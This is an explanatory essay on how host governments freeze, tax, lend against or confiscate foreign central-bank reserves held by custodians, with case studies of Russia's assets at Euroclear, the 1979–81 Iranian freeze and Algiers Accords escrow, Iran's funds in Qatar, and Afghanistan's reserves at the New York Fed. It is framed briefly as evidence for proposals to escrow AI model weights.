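# Freezing foreign sovereign assets held by custodians, and what it means for escrowed AI weights

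## What is a reserve held abroad, and what does freezing it do?

Foreign exchange reserves are the foreign currency, securities and gold that a central bank keeps so that its country can pay for imports, service foreign debts and defend its currency in a crisis. Central banks place much of this wealth with custodians abroad. A custodian holds assets for their owner and acts on the owner's instructions, but it must also obey the law of the country where it is located. The government of that country, the host government, can therefore order it not to pay. The United States gave such an order against Iran in 1979. Afghanistan's central bank lost the use of its reserves in New York in 2021, and Western governments blocked Russian funds in 2022. *The Euroclear Saga* (Balliauw, 2026) puts the Russian funds at about €290 billion.

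Weight escrow is a proposal to use a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence. A third party would keep a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough computing power can run) and hand it over to a state that had been promised access if that state were cut off. The third party would also be subject to a host government's law, so the history of frozen reserves offers evidence about whether it could hand over the weights as promised.

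### Entries in someone else's ledger

Central banks hold reserves abroad largely because the payment systems for dollars and euros, and the large markets for safe government bonds, are in the United States and Europe. A dollar balance is a debt that a bank owes and can pay only through the American payment system, and euros work the same way in Europe. A central bank could keep gold or banknotes in its own basement, but it would have to ship or sell them before it could pay a foreign supplier.

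Reserves are usually held as deposits, securities or gold. A deposit is a sum of money that another central bank or a commercial bank records that it owes the depositor. Securities, mostly government bonds, now exist almost entirely as electronic records at central securities depositories, which record who owns securities and settle trades in them. One of the largest is Euroclear, in Brussels. Lieve Mostrey, then its chief executive, told Balliauw in March 2024 that it was "the notary or the accountant of the financial markets", and that it held more than €38 trillion in securities. Gold bars physically exist, and the depositor often owns specific bars. But gold in the vaults of New York or London commonly changes hands when the vault-keeper reassigns it in the books, and an owner who wants to bring the bars home needs the vault-keeper to release them.

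A host government can therefore stop payment by instructing whoever keeps the ledger, without having to find or move anything. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600*, a December 2025 regulation on Russia's reserves, describes assets of the Russian central bank as "a claim against Union financial institutions". On this view, the Russian central bank has a right to receive money from Euroclear, but the cash on Euroclear's balance sheet belongs to Euroclear.

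### One payment, before and after a freeze

Suppose a central bank keeps $10 billion with a custodian abroad, $1 billion as a cash deposit and $9 billion in bonds. To pay a foreign grain exporter $100 million, it sends the custodian an authenticated electronic message naming the amount and the exporter's bank. The custodian checks that the message is genuine and that the account has enough cash. It then lowers the central bank's cash balance from $1 billion to $900 million, and the exporter's bank receives a matching credit. The whole payment consists of changes to two or three ledgers.

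Now suppose the host government froze the account the day before. A freeze (lawyers also call it blocking or immobilisation) is an order that forbids moving or using an asset but leaves its ownership unchanged. The custodian receives the same genuine message but does not act on it, so the exporter does not get paid. The balance stays at $1 billion, and the next statement still shows $10 billion in the central bank's name.

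The account's contents still change after that. If $500 million of the bonds mature, the issuer repays the custodian, and the central bank's holding becomes $8.5 billion in bonds and $1.5 billion in cash. Normally, the central bank would move the new cash out or buy other bonds with it, but under the freeze the cash stays with the custodian, as it has at Euroclear on a far larger scale. If the custodian invests the $1.5 billion at 3 per cent, it earns $45 million a year that it would not have earned without the freeze.

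### Four things a government can do with a blocked asset

Governments can freeze a reserve held abroad, take the income from it, lend against it, or confiscate it. Freezing is the mildest of these measures, at least in law, because the owner keeps its claim and the custodian must pay if the government lifts the order.

Taking the income means taking the $45 million and leaving the $10 billion alone. The EU did this with Euroclear's windfall income, which Euroclear earns by reinvesting cash it is barred from paying out to Russia. In *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/576* (2024), the Council of the European Union reasoned that customers' cash usually leaves a depository before the end of the day and earns the customer nothing there. It concluded that extra revenue that arises only because of the freeze is not owed to the Russian central bank, even after the freeze ends, and is not covered by the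 rules that protect a state's property. This reasoning fits the contract between a depository and its customer, but it is less convincing as an account of who lost the money, because an owner free to move its cash would have invested it and kept the interest.

Lending against the asset goes further. In the example, the host government might have the custodian exchange $1 billion of the cash for a government-backed bond, and lend the $1 billion to another state. The central bank's claim is still $10 billion on paper, but the custodian now has only $500 million in cash against the $1.5 billion it owes. If the freeze ended next month, it would need someone to cover the shortfall. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a similar "Reparations Loan" for Ukraine in September 2025. According to Balliauw, Ukraine would have repaid it only once Russia had paid reparations,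 and Belgium, as Euroclear's host, resisted because the losses could have fallen on it.

Confiscation takes away ownership permanently, so the $10 billion claim falls to zero. President George W. Bush confiscated Iraqi state funds on 20 March 2003. His order, reprinted in the U.S. Code under *Presidential authorities*, covered blocked funds in the United States held in the name of the Iraqi government, the Central Bank of Iraq and three other state bodies, with exceptions such as money used for diplomatic purposes. Title passed to the US Treasury, and Bush said the money should be used to help the Iraqi people and rebuild the country.

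All of these are acts of a government. Private creditors who try to seize a central bank's assets through the courts face a separate obstacle called immunity from execution. Under this rule, courts may not seize certain property of a foreign state to satisfy a judgment.

### The American route

The United States freezes foreign assets mainly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1994), the president may use it only against "an unusual and extraordinary threat" for which he has declared a national emergency. He can then investigate, regulate, prohibit, nullify or void almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country has an interest, provided that the property or the person handling it is subject to US jurisdiction. The exceptions include most donations of food and medicine and the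 export of "information or informational materials" that export controls do not cover, but there is no exception for central bank deposits.

The original act allowed the president to block property but not to confiscate it. Congress added the power to confiscate in October 2001, but limited it to times when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked. Bush's Iraq order relied on this power.

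A custodian that pays out despite a blocking order risks a civil penalty of up to a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum rose to $377,700 in January 2025 (PolicyRisk, *Treasury Raises Sanctions Fines to Keep Up with Inflation*). It stayed there in 2026 because a government shutdown had left officials without the price data for a new adjustment (Baker McKenzie, *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*). The fixed sum hardly matters for reserves, since the $100 million grain payment would expose the custodian to a penalty of up to $200 million. Wilful violation is also a crime, with a maximum fine of $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison under the Code of Federal Regulations.

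The law also protects a custodian that complies, because ignoring a customer's valid instruction is normally a breach of contract. Under IEEPA, compliance is "a full acquittance and discharge for all purposes of the obligation", to the extent of what the order required, and nobody is liable in any court for acts done in good faith in reliance on the order. This matters most when the government goes beyond a freeze and directs the custodian to send the assets elsewhere, since the owner might otherwise demand payment a second time. *Discharge of obligation by compliance with this part*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, gives the same discharge to holders that transferred Iranian assets on government orders.

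### The European route

In the EU, the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, issues the order as a regulation that applies directly in every member state. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/334* (2022) prohibited transactions related to managing the Russian central bank's reserves and assets, with effect from the same day. National authorities could authorise exceptions only where strictly necessary for financial stability, and the regulation also prohibited knowingly taking part in evading the ban.

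This first ban was a sanction, and EU sanctions on Russia lapse unless all 27 member states renew them every six months. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the worry in late 2025 that one government might veto the renewal and so force the assets' return. The Council responded on 12 December 2025 with a second ban, this time on any direct or indirect transfer of the reserves. It based this ban on an emergency clause in the EU's treaty provisions on economic policy, under which no single state has a veto. The ban has no expiry date and ends when Russia has stopped the war, has paid Ukraine reparations on the required scale, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) treats the freeze as effectively permanent, and argues that the Council exceeded its competence by using an economic power for a foreign policy purpose. The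 Council replies that the measure is temporary, reversible and reviewed yearly. This describes the text correctly, but an owner that will not meet the conditions has no date by which it can expect its money.

The penalties are harder to state than the American ones because neither regulation contains a scale of fines or prison terms, and EU law leaves the punishment of sanctions breaches largely to the member states. The consequences for Euroclear of paying Russia would therefore depend mainly on Belgian law and on what the Belgian supervisors who license it would do. Operators have a general defence if they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that they were breaking sanctions, and Better Regulation's *Russia sanctions non-EU subsidiaries to comply with EU law* notes that this defence extends to criminal liability. It would not help Euroclear, which knows whose account it holds.

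The European rules on protection are more detailed. EU freezing rules have long shielded those who freeze funds in good faith, unless negligence is proven. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 747/2014* (2014), on Sudan, has such a clause. In December 2024 the Council made this protection explicit for depositories holding Russian assets. According to a summary by Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/3192*, these depositories owe no interest beyond what a contract provides, and neither they nor their directors and employees are liable for managing the blocked assets unless negligence is proven. The 2025 regulation adds that nobody in the EU may satisfy a Russian claim arising from the transfer ban, and that EU courts may not enforce a judgment or arbitral award that Russia obtains over the ban. Russia can still ask a court to review whether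 the refusal to pay was lawful.

Foreign courts need not respect either set of protections. The European Commission, in *EU adopts 15th sanctions package against Russia* (2024), acknowledged that litigation and retaliation in Russia were leading to the seizure of European depositories' assets there. This risk falls mainly on custodians with offices, clients or cash in the owner's country, which face conflicting demands from two governments.

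### How a custodian might resist

A custodian that receives a freezing order, or expects one, has four possible ways to resist.

The custodian can disobey the order and carry out the owner's instruction, but the penalties deter this, and the payment might fail anyway. To pay the grain exporter, the custodian needs other banks, and usually the host country's central bank, to change their ledgers too, and the order also binds them. A US president can also declare the transfer void afterwards.

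A freeze can be challenged in court. In the United States, the 1977 act does not create a right to judicial review, so a challenger needs another legal basis, such as the Constitution, and the government may show classified evidence to the judge alone. EU regulations can be challenged in the EU's courts. In both places, the custodian has little reason to sue, and less than the owner, because the assets are not its own and the law already shields it from the owner's claims.

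Bargaining looks more promising, because both legal routes leave officials some discretion. The president can issue licences as well as prohibitions, and European authorities can grant exceptions. A custodian can accept the freeze and negotiate its terms, such as which payments may still go through, who bears the losses and who keeps the income. Euroclear did this in 2024. Balliauw reports that after long negotiations depositories could temporarily keep 10 per cent of the income as a buffer against risks such as Russian lawsuits. Such bargains may protect the custodian without helping the owner recover its money.

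The remaining option is to put the assets out of reach before a freeze order arrives, by moving them to another country or ensuring that no single government can compel or block their release. After the order, moving them is a forbidden transfer. Owners can also move their assets in advance, and Balliauw is puzzled that Russia did not bring most of its funds home before the invasion. He suspects it expected a short war and a weak Western response. Moving the funds would not have been simple anyway, because euros moved to another bank would still have depended on the European payment system. To escape that system, Russia would have had to sell its euros for something else, such as gold in its own vaults or the currency of a friendlier state.

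## How was the 1979 freeze of Iran's assets undone?

Unlike Russia in 2022, Iran seems to have tried to withdraw its money before it was frozen. On 4 November 1979, militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Reports soon reached Washington that Iran was about to withdraw its funds from American banks, and on 14 November President Jimmy Carter froze them. The freeze lasted 14 months and ended when the United States sent Iranian assets to the Bank of England to be held in escrow. After the last 52 hostages left Iran, the bank paid out the assets on terms both governments had accepted.

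### What the order covered

In *Executive Order 12170* (1979), Carter blocked all property of the Iranian government and its central bank that was under US jurisdiction or in the "possession or control of persons subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The quoted condition extended the freeze to American banks' offices abroad, which Carter's *Blocking Iranian Government Property Announcement on the President's Action* (1979) mentions.

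Nobody knew at first how much money had been frozen. Euromoney's *Why did Chase move so fast?* gives the Treasury's first estimate, from 19 November: over $4 billion in foreign branches and subsidiaries of US banks, $1.2 billion in securities and $600 million in gold at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, over $1 billion in banks in the US, and smaller sums elsewhere. But a census eight months later found more than $11 billion, according to *Economic Sanctions and the Iran Experience* by Robert Carswell, who was deputy Treasury secretary during the freeze. Interest then took the total past $12 billion. Ten American banks held $5.6 billion of it in their overseas branches.

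These banks had also lent money to Iran, which gave them a reason to welcome the freeze. Suppose a bank owes Iran $500 million on a deposit, and Iran owes the bank $300 million on a loan. By setting one debt off against the other, the bank recovers its loan at once and owes Iran only $200 million. The Treasury licensed the banks to do this with the overseas deposits, and they took more than $2 billion from them. Carswell explains that the licences were partly meant to strengthen the banks' position in court. The licences also offered a quick way to settle American claims from money that the United States only tenuously controlled.

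The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Note of a Meeting* (1979) records Carswell's visit to London on 6 December. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, could not understand why the American bank Chase had refused payments that Iran had ordered before the freeze. He thought it looked as if the United States had actively encouraged default. Carswell replied that only the first default involved payments ordered before the freeze. The Chancellor also said that the freeze, first meant to stop a withdrawal, now seemed to be used for something close to economic warfare, and Carswell agreed.

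### Did the order reach London?

Most of the overseas deposits were in Britain, at branches that had to obey British law even though their parent companies were bound by Carter's freeze. The United States had two arguments for blocking these deposits. One was that a state may regulate its own nationals, including its banks, wherever they operate. Other countries had long resented this claim. During the Vietnam War, a French court took control of an American company's French subsidiary to make it honour a contract that the US government had forbidden.

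The other argument was that dollar payments pass through banks in New York. If Iran paid a German exporter from a dollar account in London, the London bank would instruct its correspondent bank in New York to pay the exporter's correspondent bank there. The United States could block that step inside its own territory, without claiming any power over London. No court had tested this theory when Carswell wrote about it in the early 1980s. The theory did not cover deposits in other currencies, such as francs at an American bank's Paris branch. The order had originally blocked these too, but the United States released them after other governments objected.

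Iran sued the American banks in London within weeks, demanding immediate payment. The banks replied that the US order forbade them to pay. At the December meeting, Carswell asked whether Britain's Attorney General might appear in the case and argue that Iran's illegal acts should deprive it of the protection of an ordinary contract claim. The Chancellor was sympathetic about the hostages but wary of bringing policy into a matter of law. The Governor of the Bank of England said that a depositor who withdraws money does nothing illegitimate.

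The settlement came before the courts could decide. According to Carswell, some legal experts thought Iran might eventually have won, but only after a very long time. The unresolved lawsuit was nearly as good as a victory for the banks, because the money stayed where it was while the case continued. Foreign governments did nothing to help Iran recover the money while it held the hostages. But Carswell did not think Congress could have confiscated the London deposits and brought them back to the United States. Britain tolerated a freeze ordered from Washington but probably would not have accepted a confiscation.

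### What each side could deliver

By January 1981, the $12 billion in frozen assets was in three legal positions. The New York Fed held $2.4 billion in cash, securities and gold, and both its lawyers and the Attorney General had concluded that it could return them if the president ordered it to. The overseas deposits were free of American court orders, but the banks had substantial arguments for keeping them until Iran settled its loans. The remaining third was with banks and businesses in the United States, where creditors had obtained attachments, which are court orders that tie up a defendant's property so that it is available if the claimant wins. About 20 courts would have had to lift their attachments before this money could move.

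The banks bargained more than they resisted. Their lawyers had been meeting secretly with Iran's lawyers since May 1980 and keeping the US government informed. The banks wanted repayment, but Carswell recalls that none wanted to be blamed for delaying the hostages' release.

Iran had also dropped its demand for $24 billion in guarantees. It had been at war with Iraq since September 1980, its oil income had almost disappeared, and it was running short of money for imports. Ronald Reagan, who would become president on 20 January, had made clear that negotiations would end then. Carswell admits that nobody in Washington knew exactly why Iran settled when it did.

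### The Algiers Accords, step by step

The United States and Iran negotiated through Algeria. The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (19 January 1981) sets out what each had promised. Under Carter's *Statement of Adherence on the United States-Iran Agreement* (1981), the accompanying undertakings became legally binding once both governments had delivered their statements of agreement to Algeria. The US Justice Department's opinion, *Legality of the International Agreement with Iran and Its Implementing Executive Orders*, describes Algeria's central bank as the escrow agent and the Bank of England as the depositary. The Bank of England would hold the assets and carry out the Algerian central bank's instructions.

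The United States first had to send the assets from the New York Fed and the overseas branches to the Bank of England, which would hold them in the name of Algeria's central bank. The total had to reach $7.955 billion, including about 1.63 million ounces of gold that the parties valued at $939.7 million. Once Algeria's central bank confirmed that the assets had arrived, Iran had to bring about the hostages' departure immediately.

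The Algerian government would then certify to its central bank that all 52 hostages had safely left Iran. On receiving the certificate, the central bank had to instruct the Bank of England to pay, and could not consider whether the bargain was still a good one. Once Algeria issued the certificate, the United States also had to revoke its trade sanctions, withdraw its case against Iran at the International Court of Justice and bar lawsuits over the hostage-taking.

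Until Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran, either government could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. If Iran withdrew, the assets went back to the United States. If the United States withdrew, Iran still had those 72 hours to release the hostages, and if Algeria certified their departure in that time, the escrow had to pay out. This protected Iran if the United States changed its mind while the hostages were leaving.

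Only part of the $7.955 billion in escrow would go directly to Iran. The first $3.667 billion went to the New York Fed to repay loans from groups of banks that included an American one. The Bank of England kept another $1.418 billion for Iran's other debts to American banks and for disputes over deposits and interest. That left $2.87 billion for Iran straight away, a little over a third of the escrow and less than a quarter of everything Carter had frozen. The banks and Iran's central bank, Bank Markazi, had 30 days to agree on each amount owed and could then go to arbitration. Whatever remained after these debts were paid would go to Bank Markazi.

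The deposits inside the United States followed a slower timetable. The United States had six months to transfer them. Half of each transfer would go to Iran and half to a security account until the account held $1 billion. Iran would receive all of the money transferred after that.

The security account existed only to pay claims against Iran. Until every award against Iran had been paid, Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The United States did not have to set up a similar account for Iranian claimants. Under an exchange of notes with the Dutch government (1981), the Dutch central bank managed the bank that would hold the account.

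The accords also created the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which normally sits in The Hague, to decide those claims. Each government appointed three of its nine members, and those six chose the other three. The tribunal could hear claims by citizens of one country against the other government, contract disputes between the governments, and disputes about the accords themselves. Its awards were final, and courts in any country could enforce them. The tribunal's work took far longer than the hostage exchange. *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, March 2016) discusses a case that Iran filed in 1981 over American arms sales and a trust account set up to pay for them.

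### Clearing the courts out of the way

To deliver the deposits held by domestic banks, Carter had to override the claims of American creditors. He ordered the banks to hand the deposits over in the White House's *Direction to Transfer Iranian Government Assets Held by Domestic Banks*. According to a later summary by the US Supreme Court, he also revoked the licences that had let creditors acquire rights in the frozen assets, and cancelled all non-Iranian interests acquired since the freeze began. In February 1981, Reagan confirmed these orders and suspended claims in American courts that could be brought before the tribunal.

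Dames & Moore, an American engineering company with attachments against Iranian assets, argued that the president lacked the power to cancel attachments, order the transfer of the assets and suspend claims against Iran. The US Supreme Court ruled against the company in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* on 2 July 1981, 17 days before the deadline for transferring the deposits. The Court held that IEEPA, the law behind the freeze, authorised the first two actions. It found no equally direct authority for suspending claims, but upheld the suspension based on the general character of the emergency laws and Congress's long acceptance of presidents settling claims with foreign governments.

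Justice William Rehnquist explained in *Dames and Moore v. Regan* that a blocking order keeps foreign assets available to the president as a "bargaining chip". If creditors could attach those assets, they could use them up before he had a chance to negotiate. The Court also found that Dames and Moore's attachments were not property for which the Constitution required compensation, because they had been conditional and revocable from the start.

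The ruling allowed the United States to keep its promise, but only if the president chose to cancel the attachments. Iran gained no right to make him do so. Congress can also favour creditors over a foreign state, as it later did in the dispute behind *Bank Markazi v. Peterson*.

### Why the escrow paid out

According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986), the United States transferred the assets to the Bank of England on 20 January 1981. The hostages left the same day, and the main escrow ended within hours, which left little time for creditors to go to court in London or for either government to reconsider. Most of the harder questions, such as how much Iran owed each bank, were left for later.

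The trigger was also easy to check, because Algeria only had to certify that the fifty-two hostages had left Iran. Both sides could have argued over a condition such as "Iran has acted in good faith" while the Bank of England held the money. Algeria also had its reputation at stake. *The Day Algiers Secured the Release of American Hostages Held in Iran*, from the Embassy of Algeria in Washington, still presents the exchange as a national diplomatic achievement.

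Each side held something the other wanted, and the escrow meant that Iran did not have to release the hostages before the money was in London. But this protected only the first $7.955 billion. By the time the domestic deposits were due, the hostages had been home for months and Iran had lost its leverage. The United States still had a reason to transfer the deposits, because half of the early payments would fund the account that paid American claimants. Iran could also take a breach of the accords to the tribunal.

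Perhaps the most important condition was that the governments with power over the money wanted it released. Carter had ordered the freeze and now ordered the transfer, and Britain, home of the Bank of England, had no interest in stopping it. It is much less clear what would have happened if Washington had reversed its decision after the assets reached London. The gold was in a custody account there, but most of the escrow was in dollars and securities. Under the American theory of dollar payments, the United States could still have blocked a transfer when it passed through New York. This would have breached the accords, and Iran could have claimed damages, but the Bank of England could not have completed the payment by itself.

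### The $6 billion in Qatar

Iran made another exchange with the United States in 2023, but this time the money got only as far as Qatar. South Korean banks were holding about $6 billion in Iranian oil revenue that US sanctions kept Iran from collecting. Dunya News' *Qatar denies transfer of Iran's $6 billion funds to Tehran* (2026) recounts that the money moved to Qatar under a deal in which each side also freed five prisoners. Qatar holds it under a humanitarian arrangement, according to Tabnak's *قطر*, an Iranian news report. Within days of Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Washington and Doha had agreed to hold the money back.

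The 1981 certificate had triggered an immediate payment. In 2023, the prisoners' release only moved the money into another account, where the US still restricted and monitored how Iran could spend it. The Americans were already home when the US held the money back, so Iran had nothing left from the original exchange to bargain with. The money had left South Korea, but the new custodian was no freer to pay than the old one.

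The United States and Iran bargained over the money again in 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and after a ceasefire in April, Washington and Tehran reached an interim deal in June. The Hitavada's *$6 bn in frozen assets in Qatar to be released* (2026) reports that Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, announced the release of the $6 billion as part of a total of $12 billion. US officials denied that anything had been released, according to Subash's *Iran claims $6 Billion of frozen resources to be released from Qatar* (2026). Qatar also denied paying Iran, and said it was only the custodian of Iran's money. Mustafa al-Khudari's *From the hostage crisis to today's war* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary had meanwhile ordered a team to study how frozen Iranian assets could be used to repair war damage in the Gulf states.

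Fighting resumed in July, but Qatar kept looking for a deal that would free the money. In October, Qatar and Pakistan proposed giving Iran funds in exchange for unannounced nuclear inspections. Weiss (2026), in *Qatar, Pakistan propose releasing $6 billion to Iran*, describes the payment as $6 billion of interest. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD ile İran arasında 6 milyar dolarlık gizli pazarlık! Pakistan devreye girdi* reports that the $6 billion would stay in Qatar and Iran would receive only the interest on it. The second version, which would have given Iran far less, is more plausible because $6 billion could not have earned another $6 billion in three years at ordinary rates.

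Around the start of November, Qatar was trying to link the money to the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route that Iran had largely closed. Under the plan described in Adevărul's *Qatarul dorește să deblocheze active iraniene*, the United States would lift restrictions first and Iran would reopen the strait within two days. The short interval was meant to reduce how much the two sides had to trust each other, as was the speed of the 1981 exchange. But on 9 November an unnamed Iranian official denied reports of a swap involving $8 billion. Anews' *Qatar says US, Iran give ‘positive responses’ to mediation efforts* (2026) quotes the official as insisting on seven conditions, including the release of frozen assets, an end to the war and an end to the US naval blockade.

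Qatar's willingness to see the money released was therefore not enough. Qatar is the host government, but its banks need access to the American financial system, and Washington can punish foreign firms that deal with Iran. In late November, the US Treasury announced new sanctions on Iran's financial networks. According to Gulf News' *'Buried the head of the snake'* (2026), the Treasury had also widened the penalties for foreign firms that do business with the Iranian government. A Qatari bank that paid Iran without American permission could lose far more than it earned from holding the account. On 1 December, The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported that the talks were still stuck, and there was no public sign that Iran had received the $6 billion.

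## Could the New York Fed have paid out Afghanistan's reserves?

When the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, Afghanistan's central bank, Da Afghanistan Bank (DAB), had about $7 billion at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It was suddenly unclear who could give orders about that money, whereas in 1979 nobody had doubted who spoke for Iran's central bank. The New York Fed had the means to pay, but the US government did not accept anyone's signature for DAB, and paying without an accepted signature would have left the New York Fed liable to pay again. No formal order blocked the money until February 2022.

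### The week Kabul fell

Shipments of dollar notes to DAB stopped before its reserves were frozen. On Friday 13 August, with the Taliban approaching the capital, DAB learned that it would receive no more shipments. The New Arab's *Afghan currency crashes, central bank governor flees as Taliban take over Kabul* attributes this to Ajmal Ahmady, the acting governor, who said the news caused panic.

On Saturday, Barr (2021), a Republican congressman, wrote to the New York Fed's president, asking him to ensure that only representatives recognised by the Secretary of State controlled the account, and to examine large transactions more closely than automated checks would. The concern was reasonable, because authentication can confirm that a message came from the right terminal, but the operator may be acting under threat.

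Kabul fell on Sunday, and President Ashraf Ghani and Ahmady left the country. The US Treasury froze DAB's account in New York that day, according to Judge Richard Sullivan's dissent in the Second Circuit's *Havlish v. Taliban* (2026), a case about terrorism victims' claims to the money. News of the freeze came out on Tuesday, when the afghani fell 1.7 per cent to 83.5 per dollar after four days of rapid decline. On Wednesday the International Monetary Fund (IMF) withheld Afghanistan's special drawing rights, a reserve asset it creates for its members, according to Central Banking's *US and IMF block Taliban access to Afghanistan assets*.

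*US freezes nearly $9.5B in assets belonging to Afghan central bank* (Report, 2021) overstated how much the US froze. Its figure was roughly DAB's total reserves worldwide.

### What DAB owned

DAB had about $9.5 billion in reserves in June 2021, of which $7 billion was at the New York Fed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan Central Bank Reserves*. Investments made up $6.1 billion of the total. Most were US Treasury bonds and bills, which DAB had bought through either the New York Fed or an arm of the World Bank, according to Dawn's *Afghan central bank’s $10bn stash mostly out of Taliban’s reach*. The New York Fed's vaults held DAB gold worth $1.32 billion at the end of 2020, DispatchLIVE (2021) reported. The remaining $2 billion or so was in other forms, such as bank deposits. DAB's smaller holdings included shares in an investment pool at the Bank for International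 Settlements in Switzerland and in a development bank in Turkey.

These reserves supported the afghani because DAB could use its dollars and gold to buy the currency back. The blog Moneyness (2021) put the notes and coins in circulation at 293 billion afghanis, or about $3.5 billion. Banks and other customers held another 106 billion in electronic accounts at DAB, worth about $1.3 billion at the same rate. The reserves were therefore almost twice what DAB would have needed to buy back every afghani it had issued. But very little of the reserves was in Afghanistan, so DAB could do almost nothing with them once the New York Fed stopped taking its orders.

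### Who may sign for a central bank?

American law has a procedure for deciding whose orders the New York Fed can safely follow. Congress added it to the Federal Reserve Act in April 1941, when Germany had occupied much of Europe and rival authorities might claim the same account. Under the Federal Reserve's *Section 25B. Jurisdiction of suits*, the procedure works as follows:

1. A Federal Reserve bank holds property in the name of a foreign state that the United States recognises, or of that state's central bank.
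2. The state's accredited representative to the US government tells the Secretary of State who has authority over the property.
3. The Secretary of State accepts that person's authority and certifies it to the Federal Reserve bank.

If the bank then pays on that person's order, courts must presume that the payment was lawful, and the bank has no further liability for it. Section 25B does not expressly forbid payment without a certificate. But if the New York Fed had paid the Taliban without one, a later Afghan government could have sued it for the same money.

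In August 2021, the United States still recognised Afghanistan as a state but recognised no government there. Officials of the fallen republic, including its diplomats in Washington and New York, claimed that they still represented the country. One of them, Naseer Faiq, filed a court brief about the reserves in April 2022 as the republic's chargé d'affaires at the United Nations, supporting neither side (Faiq 2022, *Amended Brief of Amicus Curiae Naseer A. Faiq*). Section 25B requires accreditation to the US government, which is separate from a post at the UN. In practice, the State Department could accept any one of the competing claims, or none.

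The sanctions on the Taliban were a separate obstacle, but it is less clear whether they covered the reserves. The United States had blocked the Taliban's property for years, but DAB's reserves counted as Taliban property only if taking over the central bank gave the Taliban an interest in its assets. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions, was "strategically silent" on this question until at least 11 February 2022, according to a commentary published with OFAC's *License No. DABRESERVES-EO-2022-886895-1* (2022). Confirming that the Taliban had such an interest would have helped families of September 11 victims who were trying to collect court awards against the Taliban from the reserves.

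Accounts therefore differ on what blocked payment during those six months. Sullivan describes a Treasury freeze. *What's Happening with Afghanistan's Assets?* (Anderson 2022) puts more weight on recognition. Anderson, a former State Department lawyer, writes that the US government told American financial institutions it did not recognise any Taliban authority over DAB's assets, and that federal law obliged them to follow this view. On his account, the New York Fed was waiting for a valid signatory and could not have paid without one, even with a licence.

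### Executive Order 14064, clause by clause

President Joe Biden replaced this uncertain position with a formal block on 11 February 2022. In *Protecting Certain Property of Da Afghanistan Bank* (Biden 2022), he declared a national emergency under IEEPA, the law that US presidents use for most freezes, and named the threat as Afghanistan's humanitarian crisis and the possibility of a deeper economic collapse. Blocking a central bank's money is an odd response to its country's economic collapse, but Biden reasoned that the money had to be preserved if it was to help Afghans later, and he noted that terrorism victims had already made claims on it.

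Section 1(a) of the order blocks all DAB property that American financial institutions held in the United States on that date. Unlike Carter's order, it does not extend to American banks' branches abroad.

Section 1(b) required those institutions to move the property into a single account at the New York Fed, which made the money easier to monitor. Anderson adds that the move brought any lawsuits before the federal appeals court in New York, which had the most experience with central bank assets.

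Section 1(c) lets the government permit exceptions through licences, but DAB could not rely on any contract or licence that predated the order, including its account agreement with the New York Fed. Section 2 overrides earlier executive orders to the extent that they affected the same property, so nobody had to decide whether the older Taliban sanctions covered that property.

Most of the other clauses concern enforcement. Section 3 bans evading the order or conspiring to violate it. Under section 5, the government did not have to warn anyone in advance, because an owner who was warned could move funds instantly. Section 6 gives the Treasury the powers to carry out the order, and section 7 exempts official US government business. Section 9 prevents anyone from suing the United States on the basis of the order itself.

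The $3.5 billion figure that dominated the news coverage comes from the licence that OFAC issued to the New York Fed on the same day as the order, which does not mention it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2022), the licence "authorizes and compels" the New York Fed to move $3.5 billion into a separate blocked account, still in DAB's name, and then to transfer that money for the benefit of the Afghan people once someone certified under section 25B gives the instruction. The licence allows the New York Fed to sell bonds or gold to raise the cash, and prohibits any other use of the blocked property.

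This arrangement needed a Treasury licence and a non-Taliban signatory accepted by the State Department. Anderson points out that the signatory could block a transfer by refusing to sign, and the government could withdraw the licence if it disliked the recipient. DAB's management in Kabul had no part in either decision. The $3.5 billion later went to a fund in Switzerland. In January 2026, the president extended the emergency for another year (Federal Register, 2026).

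### Could the New York Fed have resisted?

The New York Fed could technically have paid more easily than almost any other custodian, because it keeps accounts for banks itself. But it would have needed a bank willing to receive the money for the Taliban-controlled DAB, and that bank would have risked breaking sanctions. The New York Fed would also have been paying without the protection of section 25B and against its own government's wishes. After 11 February 2022, paying would also have violated the blocking order.

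The best opportunity to pay was before Kabul fell, when DAB's officials could give valid orders and the New York Fed could have carried them out. But by the last weekend, an order to move several billion dollars would have looked like the suspicious transaction that Barr wanted the New York Fed to stop.

The New York Fed could have asked a judge to decide who represented DAB, but this would have helped little because American courts leave the recognition of governments to the president. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP 2022) described the US government's position that a court could not treat the reserves as Taliban property without implying recognition of the Taliban. The government made that argument against creditors, but a judge asked to pay DAB's new management would have faced the same problem. Even Sullivan, who thought the victims should win, accepted that only the executive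 can recognise a foreign state.

In June 2022 the New York Fed gave the court in a creditors' case its views on how far immunity protected the property of foreign central banks, according to *Owens v. Taliban*. Those views concerned private claims on the account and did not challenge the government's block. DAB, the account's owner, was in an even weaker position. Anderson found in February 2022 that neither the Taliban nor the former government had appeared in federal court to defend DAB's interest in the money.

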